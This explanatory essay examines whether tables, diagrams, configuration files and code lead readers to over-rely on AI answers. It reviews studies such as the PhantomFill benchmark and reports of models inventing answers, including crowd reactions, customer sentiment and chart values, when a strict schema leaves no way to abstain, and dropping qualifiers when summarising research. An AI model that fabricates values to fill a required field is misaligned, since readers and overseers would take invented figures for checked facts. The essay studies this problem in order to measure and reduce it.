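# Do structured outputs such as diagrams, tables and code carry unearned authority?

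## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A structured output is an answer that an AI model gives in a fixed form, such as a table, diagram, configuration file or program, instead of free prose. Programmers ask for structured outputs because other software can read them, and ordinary users because they can scan or reuse them. People often call the result an artifact when it stands on its own, as a finished document, chart, app or script does. An assistant asked about a company's finances might reply with two paragraphs that include "roughly" and "I could not find", or with a table of figures that all look equally reliable.

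Critics argue that diagrams, tables and code leave little room for doubt, so models express less of it and readers believe the result more than its accuracy warrants. The complaint is part of a wider one about AI interfaces. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* reports that some researchers blame an "illusion of certainty": medical software, for instance, often presents a diagnosis as a clear outcome with no indication of confidence, partly because the model has no way to calculate one.

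A well-known example is Microsoft's February 2023 demonstration of its new Bing chatbot, which summarised a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap and then compared Gap with a rival, Lululemon. According to Website Planet's *AI-Powered Bing Makes Errors in Demo Just Like Rival Bard*, the request was for a table. The independent researcher Dmitri Brereton checked the figures against the companies' own reports, in a post listed in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Bing gave Lululemon's gross margin as 58.7%, a number that appears nowhere in the company's report, instead of 55.9%, and its diluted earnings per share as $1.65 instead of $2.00. The cash and inventory figures were right for Lululemon but wrong for Gap. Nothing in the layout distinguished the correct figures from the wrong ones, and by Brereton's account no one noticed the errors.

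The case shows how an invented value can reach a reader as an ordinary-looking table cell, but it doesn't show that the table made the value more believable. Bing had already made the same kind of mistake in sentences. Its summary put Gap's operating margin at 5.9%, when the report had 4.6%, or 3.9% after adjustments (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). Viewers seem to have missed that error too. Testing whether a table makes an invented value more believable requires some definitions.

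### Hedges, schemas and calibration

In 1973 the linguist George Lakoff gave the name "hedges" to words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". His list includes words that sharpen a claim, such as "very" and "strictly speaking", as well as words that soften it, such as "sort of" and "roughly". Later writers mostly use the term more narrowly. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), on how language models express doubt in words, separates strengthening ("I am sure that") from hedging ("might have"), and ties both to how much responsibility speakers will take for what they say. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, likewise treat a model's hedges as signals of its commitment to the truth of a statement. In the narrow sense, a hedge is any word or mark that lowers the strength of a claim, such as "probably", a dashed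 line for an uncertain link in a diagram, or a question mark in a table cell.

A schema specifies which fields a structured output must contain and which values each may take. The best-known language for writing schemas is JSON Schema, which covers JSON, a text format made of named fields and their values. The draft internet standard *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) describes a schema as something that may assert constraints on a document. Suppose a programmer requires a field called "operating margin" and allows only a number in it. Software that enforces the schema will accept 5.9 and reject "about 5.9, though I could not find it in the filing". The programmer could also have allowed "not known" as an escape value, which is a permitted way to leave the question open.

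Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model that attaches "80% sure" to a hundred answers is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Researchers usually summarize such gaps in a single number, the calibration error. Hedges in words are harder to score because "probably" has no fixed percentage. To score them, Terranova and colleagues showed a model's hedged answers to native speakers of seven languages. The speakers marked a lower and an upper bound for the confidence each answer seemed to express, and the researchers fitted a probability distribution to those bounds.

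### Trust and reliance

Everyday talk of "trusting a table" conflates an attitude with a behaviour. In *Trust in automation*, the standard reference on the subject, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or copying a figure into a report. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they have a low opinion of.

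Trust and reliance also need different instruments. A questionnaire can capture an attitude, while reliance has to come from watching what people do. One common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which compares a person's estimate before and after seeing the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

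A reader who first guesses a margin of 4%, sees 6% in a table and settles on 5.5% has a weight of advice of 0.75, because the reader moved three quarters of the way to the table's figure. A weight of 0 means the reader ignored the table, and a weight of 1 means the reader adopted its figure.

Some researchers confuse trust with reliance. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) compare two experiments that both set out to measure trust. One counted how often people followed the machine's prediction, and the other used a survey scale. They warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly assume that people will act on the trust they report, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly infer an attitude behind it. The claim about structured output is fundamentally about reliance, because readers accept an answer by acting on it. A high rating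 for how trustworthy a chart looks is at best indirect evidence that readers will act on it.

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting advice that is right. A format that makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance, so we can't tell whether a rise in acceptance is good or bad without counting the errors.

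### Unearned authority

A format carries unearned authority when, with content held fixed, it raises readers' acceptance by more than it raises accuracy. Content is held fixed when two representations are informationally equivalent. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) defines them as equivalent if a reader could infer everything in either one from the other. A list of coordinates and a plot of the same points are equivalent, but a paragraph containing "probably" and a table with no mark of doubt are not, because nobody could recover the "probably" from the table.

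In percentage points, the definition comes to:

$$\text{unearned authority} = (\text{rise in acceptance}) - (\text{rise in accuracy})$$

with authority unearned whenever the result is above zero. Here is an example with invented numbers. A model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. One group of readers sees the answers in prose and accepts 75 of them. Another group sees the same answers in a table and accepts 88. Acceptance has gone up by 13 points and accuracy by none, since the answers are identical, so all 13 points are unearned.

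The same content is equally accurate in any format, but a format can still earn extra acceptance on this definition if it allows errors to be corrected before anyone sees the answer. Because the table puts figures in named cells, software could look each one up in the company's filing and correct it. Suppose this check corrects 13 of the 30 wrong answers. The model's starting answers were the same, but the table that readers see is now right 83% of the time, and the extra acceptance matches the extra accuracy.

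| Invented numbers, per 100 answers | Prose | Table, untested | Table, tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 70 | 83 |
| Accepted | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| Rise in acceptance over prose | – | 13 | 13 |
| Rise in accuracy over prose | – | 0 | 13 |
| Unearned points | – | 13 | 0 |

If a weaker test raised accuracy only to 78%, 8 of the points would be earned and 5 unearned. Readers in the example also accept five more prose answers than are right. Because the definition compares changes, it doesn't count that excess, which has nothing to do with the table.

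The measure doesn't measure harm, though. If readers had accepted only 50 of the prose answers, a table that raised this to 63 would still have 13 unearned points, even though it brought readers closer to the 70 they should accept. The harm also depends on which extra answers readers accept. Suppose the prose readers accepted 55 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The unearned total is 13 whether the table readers accept 68 right and 20 wrong, or 58 right and 30 wrong. In the first case the change of format has done them no harm, but in the second they have accepted every error the model made.

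### Five premises

The argument that structured outputs carry unearned authority breaks down into five premises.

1. These formats leave less room for doubt than prose does.
2. Models express less doubt in them.
3. The lost doubt was informative.
4. Readers accept the structured version more readily.
5. The extra acceptance is not matched by extra accuracy.

Premises 4 and 5 are enough to establish unearned authority as defined. The other three are meant to explain where it comes from and why it would harm readers, and each can be false on its own. If a model uses "probably" as often in right answers as in wrong ones, a table that omits the word loses no useful information. If models' tables contain as much hedging as their prose and readers still accept the tables too readily, the cause must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how tidy a table looks, and adding a confidence column might not help much.

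Testing premise 1 requires inspection more than experiment, comparing what each notation permits (a number-only field, an optional comment, a dashed arrow) with what a sentence can do. Premise 2 is a separate claim because what models do with a format can differ from what it allows. To test it, researchers put the same questions to the same model in prose and in a structured format, then count the hedges and the abstentions, meaning the cases where the model declines to answer because the evidence does not support an answer. The cleanest version uses questions that have no answer in the supplied text, because any concrete value is then a fabrication and nobody has to judge how doubtful the model ought to have been. *PhantomFill* (2026) uses this design and notes that earlier work on abstention had elicited only free text.

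To test premise 3, the researcher sorts a model's prose answers by how strongly the model hedged and checks whether the more hedged answers are wrong more often. Good calibration on average is not enough. A model that says it is "70% sure" of every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its hedges don't help a reader decide which answers to check.

Testing premise 4 requires an experiment on people, and such experiments usually follow the judge-advisor design, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces to research on human advice. A "judge" receives advice from an "advisor", here the AI, and decides what to do with it. Many studies count how often the judge's decision agrees with the AI's, but that count includes people who would have reached the same answer alone. To identify them, researchers can record each judge's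 first answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis review used a sequential procedure like this. To test format, the researcher would randomly assign readers to see the same answer in prose or in a table.

Here "the same answer" has to mean informationally equivalent. The most obvious and easiest experiment is to ask a model for prose, ask it again for a table, and show each to a different group. But the prose will probably include hedges and reasons that the table lacks. If the table group accepts more, the layout may have persuaded them, or they may have had less reason to doubt. Such a study is a useful measure of what happens when users switch from one kind of answer to the other, but it can't test premise 4. Brereton's complaint about the 2023 demonstrations has the same flaw to a greater degree. Brereton wrote that everyone noticed when Google's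 chatbot, Bard, got a fact about a space telescope wrong in an advertisement, but no one noticed Bing's errors. The two cases differ in subject, company and audience as well as in format, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tables.

A better design has four versions of each answer: prose with a hedge, prose without one, a table with a mark of doubt, and a table without one. Comparing the unhedged prose with the unmarked table isolates the effect of the format, and comparing the two prose versions isolates the effect of the hedge.

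Two representations with the same content can still differ in how easy they are to use. Larkin and Simon call them computationally equivalent only if they contain the same information and readers can draw the same inferences from both with the same ease and speed. A peak that takes some work to find in a list of coordinates is obvious on a graph. Readers might therefore accept charts more often because they checked them and found them correct, rather than because the format misled them. But they might not check. How to Speak Data's *Hallucinations in AI Analytics* describes a dashboard about workers and retirees that a data-visualisation professional built with Anthropic's Claude. Its headline figure placed the peak surplus of workers in 2008, but the lines on the chart below showed it in 2001. Four professionals discussed the dashboard on their show and none noticed the discrepancy. The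 writer guesses that the attractive styling was to blame, but automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, would also explain it.

To test Premise 5, the researcher must therefore know which answers are right and report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately for each format. Overall agreement with the AI is not enough. Raees and Papangelis observe that people who follow a highly accurate system on every decision will do well and appear to rely on it appropriately, although they have only complied. The researcher should also measure accuracy on the answers as readers received them, after any tests the format made possible. This matters most for code, since a user can run a program and see it fail.

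## What diagrams, tables, configuration files and code can say about doubt

According to Premise 1, structured formats leave less room for doubt than prose does. Suppose an engineer is documenting a company's software services, which are programs that run separately and send each other requests. The engineer writes, "Service A probably calls service B, but I have not seen the code." "Probably" gives a rough degree of belief. The rest of the sentence gives the basis for that belief, which is arguably more useful because a colleague can see from it how to settle the matter.

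Here is the same claim in four other forms, each written the way an engineer normally would.

| Form | Usual version | What a reader would conclude | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Service A probably calls service B, but I have not seen the code | The call is likely, and the writer has not checked | – |
| Table row | Caller: A. Callee: B | A calls B | Degree and basis are gone |
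| Diagram | A → B | A calls B | Degree and basis are gone |
| YAML key | `depends_on: [service-b]`, under `service-a` | A needs B | Degree and basis are gone, and "calls" has become "needs" |
| Function call | `service_b.get_customer(id)` | A calls B to look up a customer | Degree and basis are gone, and a purpose has appeared |

The table row and the arrow state the claim without either qualifier, so a reader can't tell them from a row or arrow that the engineer confirmed by reading the code. Readers may also draw conclusions from a missing arrow. If a diagram shows ten services and no arrow from A to C, most people will assume that A doesn't call C, although the engineer may not have looked. So an engineer who is unsure about A and B can't stay neutral by leaving the arrow out.

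Docker Compose, a tool for running several services together, uses configuration files written in YAML, a text format made of named keys and their values. Listing service B under service A's `depends_on` key instructs Compose to start B before A, and it will do so however unsure the engineer was that A needs B.

Unlike a description, the function call can make the claim true, because A calls B when service A runs that line. But if someone asks a model to reconstruct service A from the engineer's notes, the model has to write a function name and an argument, and the notes contain neither. Anyone who reads the reconstruction will form a belief about what A requests from B, with no evidence for it.

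### Why a drawing has to commit

John Locke described a general idea of a triangle that is neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, and George Berkeley replied in 1710 that nobody could form such an idea. Berkeley's point holds for drawings, whether or not it holds for ideas. The sentence "the field is a triangle" leaves the angles open, but anyone who draws the field has to give it particular angles, even if they don't know the real ones.

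*Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) gives an example of how this can mislead. In a drawing of a triangle whose angles are all acute, a perpendicular dropped from the top corner to the base lands inside the triangle. Someone who took the drawing to stand for all triangles would conclude that the perpendicular always lands inside, but if a base angle is obtuse, it lands outside, on an extension of the base.

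Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander built a theory around this property, which they call specificity, in *A Cognitive Theory of Graphical and Linguistic Reasoning* (1995). A system of representation is specific if its users have to settle certain kinds of information before anyone can interpret the result. Systems differ in how much they let a user leave open. In the most restrictive, each representation fits exactly one state of affairs. Others allow limited abstraction, typically through a convention or a key that lets one picture cover several states of affairs, whereas ordinary language has no such limit.

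A blank table cell can express doubt, but only in a limited way. Suppose an engineer knows that service A calls either B or C, but not both, and doesn't know which. The engineer can write that in one sentence. In a table with a column for each service, the engineer can leave the cells for B and C blank, but then the reader learns only that both calls are uncertain, not that A makes exactly one of them.

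Stenning and Oberlander argue that specificity is a large part of why diagrams are easy to reason with, since a reader looking at one definite situation has fewer possibilities to keep in mind. But specificity also makes diagrams poorly suited to showing that a question is open.

Shimojima (2015), in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, discusses over-specific diagrams under the heading "projection of disjunctive constraints". The rules of drawing can force a choice that the drawer lacks the knowledge to make. Someone sketching a town from memory may recall that the bakery is on the high street but not on which side. They have to put the mark on one side or the other, and a reader will take either position as information. Software diagrams have the same problem. In UML, a standard notation for them, a sequence diagram has one arrowhead for calls where A waits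 for a reply and another for calls where A carries on without one. An engineer who hasn't seen the code doesn't know which is right but has to pick one.

In some notations the forced detail is false. Euler circles represent groups as circles and shared members as overlaps. If four engineers each belong to a different three of four teams, any three teams have a member in common, but nobody is on all four. Circles can't show this correctly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Helly's theorem guarantees that if every three of four convex regions in a plane overlap, all four overlap somewhere. The drawing will therefore include a space for someone on all four teams, and a reader who relies on it will wrongly conclude that such a person exists, a mistake that a list of members would not cause.

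A specific drawing need not mislead readers who know which details to ignore, however. People who learn Euclid's geometry learn not to measure the angles in the figure, because the proof doesn't depend on them. Logicians have written such habits down as rules, and the encyclopedia describes two formal systems for Euclid's proofs. FG requires the reasoner to draw every case that a construction could produce. Eu requires only one drawing, and its rules determine which features of that drawing hold in general. Readers of an architecture diagram have no comparable rule for deciding which arrows to rely on.

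Leaving a question open is different from answering it with "probably". The encyclopedia's example of information that is hard to draw is that it is either raining or not raining. For services A and B, the engineer could leave the question open by supplying two diagrams, one with the arrow and one without, but these would not show which one the engineer thinks is more likely. The theory of specificity explains why drawings have trouble with open alternatives. Showing how strongly someone believes something, and on what basis, is a further problem.

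### Which formats actually rule doubt out

The theory applies to what a notation permits, and that varies widely. Some formats can't express doubt at all. Suppose a programmer's schema requires the field `a_calls_b` and makes it an enum, so its value must come from a fixed list, here "yes" and "no". The engineer's claim doesn't fit, and a model filling the field must choose one value, even if it has to fabricate an answer. JSON makes this worse because it has no syntax for comments, so nobody can add a note beside the value.

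Adding "unknown" to the list helps, but choosing it would understate what the engineer knows, which is that the call is likely. A field with the values "confirmed", "probable", "unknown" and "ruled out" would record that likelihood, and a second field could record the source of the belief. The programmer who writes the schema decides, usually before seeing any cases, how much doubt anyone can record.

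An engineer could show doubt about an arrow by writing "probably" beside it or drawing it as a dashed line, but by convention most people do neither. A dashed line also needs a key, unlike the word "probably" in prose. A dashed arrow already represents a reply in UML sequence diagrams and a dependency in class diagrams, so a reader who knows the notation could easily misread the engineer's mark of doubt.

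Many other formats have an established way to express doubt. Charts have error bars, tables can hold ranges such as "4–5%", and both YAML and programming languages have comments. The engineer could write `# unconfirmed, code not seen` after the YAML key and keep everything in the original sentence.

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that very few formats are as restrictive as the two-value enum. None of the four structured versions in the table above had to be so bare. If a writer or model leaves out a comment that the format allows, the fault lies with the writer or model, not the format. I think the objection largely succeeds against the strict version of the premise, that structured formats prevent people from expressing doubt. They do so only where a schema is closed or a notation forces a choice, as with the two arrowheads.

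Structured formats can express doubt, but less easily than prose. A writer can hedge a sentence with a word that every reader understands, whereas a diagram needs a mark and an explanation of the mark. Hedges in structured formats are also easier to lose. An engineer might put a warning about a key in a YAML comment, but software that loads the file normally discards comments. A program that draws a diagram from the file will then receive the key without the warning, so only people who open the file will see it.

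Structure can also make doubt easier to show. If a table of ten services has a column headed "How do we know?", the engineer has to state the basis for each entry or leave a visibly empty cell. In a paragraph about the same services, the engineer could leave out the basis for nine of them without anyone noticing. So the room for doubt in an answer depends less on whether the answer is structured than on whether someone designed a place for doubt in it.

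### How qualifiers get lost on the way

Much of the trouble comes when people or programs convert one form into another. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes the general pattern and calls it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws an inference from evidence and then passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can no longer judge whether the inference was sound and has to trust the person who made it.

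The engineer's arrow is a small example of uncertainty absorption. A colleague who plans to shut down service B sees A → B in the diagram and writes in the plan that A must change first, "because A calls B". The manager who approves the plan is two steps away from an engineer who never saw the code. The second step, the colleague's plan, was in prose. People often absorb uncertainty in memos and conversations as well as in diagrams.

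Latour and Woolgar (1979), in *Laboratory Life*, followed a similar process in science. Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and the book sorts the statements in its papers and conversations into five types:

1. Conjectures, which mostly appear at the ends of papers or in private talk.
2. Claims that come with remarks on how good the evidence is, such as "It is unlikely that".
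3. Claims inside a milder frame, such as "is generally assumed to be", or with a reference to whoever reported them.
4. Bare assertions that one thing has a certain relationship with another, which are typical of textbooks.
5. Facts so familiar that nobody mentions them except to newcomers.

Latour and Woolgar call the framing expressions modalities. Deleting the modality turns a type 3 statement into a type 4 statement. In their example, a hormone's structure "was reported to be X" and later "is X". The engineer's sentence is roughly type 2, and the arrow turns it into type 4 in a single step.

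In the laboratory, though, a claim usually lost its modalities after other scientists had argued over it and stopped objecting. Kuukkanen, in *Demystification of early Latour*, reads the scheme as a way of labelling statements by how generally people accept them and how stable that acceptance is. On that reading, the absence of a qualifier carries some information, because a textbook sentence has typically survived disputes that a conjecture has not. But when an engineer draws an arrow or a program draws a chart, the qualifier disappears without any dispute. A reader who has learned from textbooks that unqualified statements are usually settled will then give the arrow unearned credit.

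Scientists can also drop qualifiers too early. In one exchange in Latour's notes, a scientist called John asks whether any clinical group has reported a certain substance in tumour cells. Spencer recalls a conference abstract that presented it "as a well-known fact". When John asks what the evidence was, Spencer describes it but ends with "Maybe, I'm not sure". John learned of the doubt by questioning someone who had read the abstract, which readers of a chart can seldom do.

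### From "nearly 70,000" to 70,000

Software that turns text into charts does this kind of conversion automatically. *UncertaintyVis* (Zhang, Aurelia and Tang, 2026) argues that existing systems, including GistVis and ChartifyText, extract the numbers from a passage and discard the words that qualify them. Its main example is an article on the Chinese car industry, which describes a research centre of "nearly 70,000 square meters" built by Hesai. A conventional system extracts 70,000 and draws a bar of exactly that height. The paper argues from examples like this one, which show that qualifiers get lost but not how often.

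To find out what such systems would need to preserve, Zhang and colleagues collected 211 expressions of uncertainty from 12 documents in eight domains, including politics, medicine and sport. They sorted the expressions into four categories and designed a mark for each category. Most fell into more than one, so the expressions received 384 labels in total.

| Category | Example | Labels | Mark on a bar chart |
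|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential derivation | 10,000 students, 6,000 of them in engineering, so 4,000 elsewhere | 161 | Diagonal hatching and a question-mark badge |
| Surface form normalization | "2.5M" next to "2,500,000" | 112 | A thicker border; a click reveals the original wording |
| Precision boundaries | "approximately 15%", "between 4% and 5%", "more than 8%" | 79 | A wavy top, a bracketed range or a gradient |
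| Non-inferable gaps | "significant improvement", with no figures | 32 | "N/A" where the bar would stand |

Their notion of uncertainty is broader than doubt. Someone who writes "2.5M" for 2,500,000 may not be hedging, and the figure of 4,000 students follows from the other two numbers by subtraction. Only the last two categories clearly concern values that the author didn't know or didn't state exactly, and they account for 111 of the 384 labels, or 29%. The hatching on derived values is still useful because it marks the figure as somebody's inference and lets readers see the calculation. That partly reverses what March and Simon described.

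Even here, a drawing can be more specific than the text it represents. "Slightly higher than 15%" gives no number for the difference, but a gradient on a bar must have a height. Zhang and colleagues chose 3% for "slightly higher", 5% for "higher" and 8% for "much higher". These choices are reasonable and consistently applied, but a reader who measured the gradient would get a figure that isn't in the original text. The wavy line for "approximately" avoids the problem because it has no obvious length to measure.

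In this system, researchers first highlight the uncertain expressions by hand. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then extracts the values, assigns the categories and recommends a type of chart, and ordinary software draws the chart. The designers kept the hedges by adding fields to GPT-4's JSON output for the kind of uncertainty and the original wording. Where the text gives no number, the value is null.

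Twelve university graduates aged 23 to 30 tested the charts. After an introduction to the categories and their marks, they did 12 tasks picking the text that matched a chart and 12 picking the chart that matched a text, with four options each time. They picked the right text 85% of the time and the right chart 76% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. When picking charts, they had the most trouble with line charts, with accuracies of 50% and 42% on two items. One participant took the fading gradient for visual noise. Another rejected a flat reference line for a rate "kept below 6.5% for 10 years", reasoning that a real rate would have moved up and down.

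The participants also read whole documents, some with the new charts and some as plain text. Reading with charts tended to take less mental effort, and 75% of participants preferred it. These results are tentative because there were only 12 participants. The comparison was also with plain text rather than ordinary charts, so it can't show whether an ordinary bar at exactly 70,000 would have misled anyone. The matching tasks give firmer support for the narrower claim that a chart can express "nearly" and that people who have learned the mark can usually read it. Charts therefore seem to lose hedges because of how text is converted into them, not because the format can't express them.

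### Shortening or structure?

Charts and tables are usually shorter than the passages they are based on. Perhaps models drop qualifiers whenever they condense a text, and the format has little to do with it. Prose summaries are the natural comparison, since they shorten the text without changing its form.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with their sources, 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding. It can turn a result about particular patients into a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantifier. It can change the past tense ("was associated with") to the present ("is associated with"). Or it can turn a description into a recommendation. In one case, the original reported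 that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without other treatment. The model's summary called the drug an effective and safe option for young people with the disease.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one of these broad conclusions. Summaries written in response to a simple request contained them more often: 46 of DeepSeek's did, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3 70B's. Most of the models did worse when asked to avoid inaccuracies, and DeepSeek's count rose to 87. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the results show that a model can drop important limits on a claim even in ordinary prose.

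Shortening alone doesn't explain the loss of scope. All the models condensed the same medical abstracts, yet only 19 of Claude 2's summaries had broad conclusions, one fewer than the originals. For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. These were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, though experts may have some tendency to broaden them too. The published coefficient and standard error put the experts' odds at about 1.35 times the articles', with a 95% interval from roughly 0.8 to 2.4. The odds for the models' summaries were almost five times those for the experts'.

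The study measures how broad a claim is, not how strongly the writer hedges it. Many of the broadened summaries still contained words such as "may" or "suggests", so a researcher who counted only hedges would have rated them well, even though they had dropped the dose, the duration or the group of patients. A count of hedges in tables would miss similar omissions. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, add that generics such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" can lead people to overgeneralise, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. An unlabelled arrow is much like a generic, because a reader can't tell whether A calls B on every request or once a year.

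None of these studies asked the same model for a short paragraph and an equally short table, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from shortening and how much from structure. The length of each qualifier gives a rough guide, though. "But I have not seen the code" takes seven words, and a writer trying to be brief might well cut it from prose too. "Nearly" takes one word in prose and a single tilde on a chart, so brevity is a poor reason to leave it out. If a model keeps "nearly" in a one-line summary but drops it from a table cell with plenty of room, the format is the more likely cause.

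## Models that decline to answer in prose but invent answers in a form

Premise 2 is easiest to test with questions whose answers aren't in the input, because any concrete value a model gives is then made up. In July 2026 the independent researcher Rana Muhammad Usman published *PhantomFill*, a benchmark that tests thirteen models on such questions and varies only the answer format.

### One question in three formats

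Usman generated 40 social media posts on subjects such as health, city policy and parenting. Each came with engagement counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting.

In the prose version, a model wrote two to four sentences and could say that it had no replies to go on. The lenient form was a JSON schema that let the model put `insufficient_evidence` in an enum field and null in a text or list field. The strict form allowed neither, so the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name at least a set number of themes and supply a representative reaction.

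A short program scored the JSON by checking for concrete values. Prose is harder to score, so Usman used another language model as a judge. A second judge from a different model family agreed with it on 93% of answers, although agreement was lower after correcting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect).

| Share of answers with an invented reaction (%) | Prose | Lenient form | Strict form |
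|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100 | 98–100 | 100 |
| Mean of all thirteen | 75 | 77 | 85 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and in all 40 strict forms, whose schema had no value for abstention. In one strict form it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen. The 95% intervals are 0 to 13% for prose and 91 to 100% for the strict form, so sampling error can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5 never invented anything in the lenient form, which was also JSON but had a value for abstention, so JSON alone did not cause the inventions.

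Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 did the reverse, inventing reactions in more than half of its prose answers but in none of the strict forms, because it refused all 40 and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. Opus 4.8 refused 39 of 53 strict forms. Its rate of invented answers rose from 0% to 9% and 13%, but those percentages represent only five and seven answers, too few to show much of a trend.

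Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination". The table supports this for GPT-5.5, but much less for the other models. Eight of the nine open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) already invented reactions in 82 to 100% of their prose answers. All nine reached 100% in the strict form, but this is weak evidence about the effect of format because most of them could hardly get worse. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus abstained reliably in prose, and only GPT-5.5 changed its behaviour completely.

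The strict form also permits only fabricated sentiments, so a model can be honest in that field only by breaking the format. A rate of 100% shows that the model follows schemas, and one could reasonably blame the programmer who wrote the schema. The lenient form is a fairer test of premise 2, since a model can abstain there as well as in prose. On average, the thirteen models invented reactions at nearly the same rate in prose answers (75%) and lenient forms (77%), but some models changed much more. Gemma 4 e4B rose from 65% to 92% and Mistral 7B from 82% to 100%, while Gemma 4 26B fell from 88% to 60%.

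PhantomFill contains one very clear case of a model that declines to answer in prose but invents an answer in a form, and it shows that this depends on the form having no escape value. It doesn't show that models in general express less doubt in JSON. The study has a single author, synthetic inputs and 40 trials in most cells, and newer models have since replaced the four it tested from OpenAI and Anthropic.

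### Which fields a model invents

Usman repeated the test with 20 customer support tickets. Each listed details such as the call's length and priority, but had a note that nobody had transcribed the call in place of the customer's message. GPT-5.5 behaved as before, with fabrication rates of 0% in prose, 0% in the lenient form and 100% in the strict form.

This time Usman scored each field of the strict form separately. In 20 trials, GPT-5.5 always filled the enum for the customer's sentiment with a concrete value, and it invented entries in the list of complaints in 3. The schema also required a customer quote, but the model never invented one. The field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available". The abstract's statement that GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard" therefore doesn't match the paper's count of invented customer quotes.

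Some of the 20 enum values that Usman's scoring counts as invented may be reasonable guesses stated without a hedge. One ticket had high priority and three previous contacts, and GPT-5.5 reported that the customer was "frustrated". A person who saw the same details might well say that the customer was probably frustrated, and few would call that a fabrication, but the enum gave GPT-5.5 no way to add "probably".

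Either way, GPT-5.5 expressed doubt only in the field that allowed it. This is good evidence for the link between premises 1 and 2, at least for this model. Someone who read the entire JSON object would see the warning "no quote available" and might wonder where "frustrated" came from. A dashboard that plots only the sentiment field would lose that warning, much as software loses comments when it loads a YAML file.

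None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customers in any format. With the transcripts restored, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every field correctly in all 20 trials, so the refusals were due to the missing evidence rather than general caution. But Sonnet, which refused every strict ticket form, had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of strict forms about posts. Usman suggests that safety training may teach models that making up a person's words is harmful but describing a crowd is ordinary inference. Requiring a verbatim quote may also have made the missing information more obvious.

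Haiku, too, invents answers more often on some subjects than on others. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes software that helps AI agents plan changes to genomes. Six of its fields, such as the predicted number of off-target sites, can be filled only by running the software, so a model without it has to invent any number it gives. With a plain prompt, Haiku 4.5 gave concrete values for 237 of 240 such fields. The same model had refused every strict form in PhantomFill, so a low fabrication rate on one kind of form is a poor guide to what a model will do with another.

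### Other models and real documents

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, described a similar problem seven months before PhantomFill. Testers removed all the images from a benchmark of questions about charts and recorded how often the model answered anyway. Some prompts had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer".

| Answered without the image (%) | Lenient output requirements | Strict output requirements |
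|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.1 | 34.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 54.0 | 88.8 |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to GPT-5.2 putting instructions first when they conflicted with abstaining. The comparison is valuable because it comes from the developer and concerns a different task. It also shows that the effect isn't inevitable. GPT-5.1 answered about a third of the questions whatever the format, which suggests that the strict prompts weren't inherently more likely to produce answers. A change between the two versions made the newer model more sensitive to format. GPT-5.2 also answered more often than GPT-5.1 under lenient requirements, so format accounts for only part of its decline. The baseline safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses other tests of deception and doesn't repeat the comparison.

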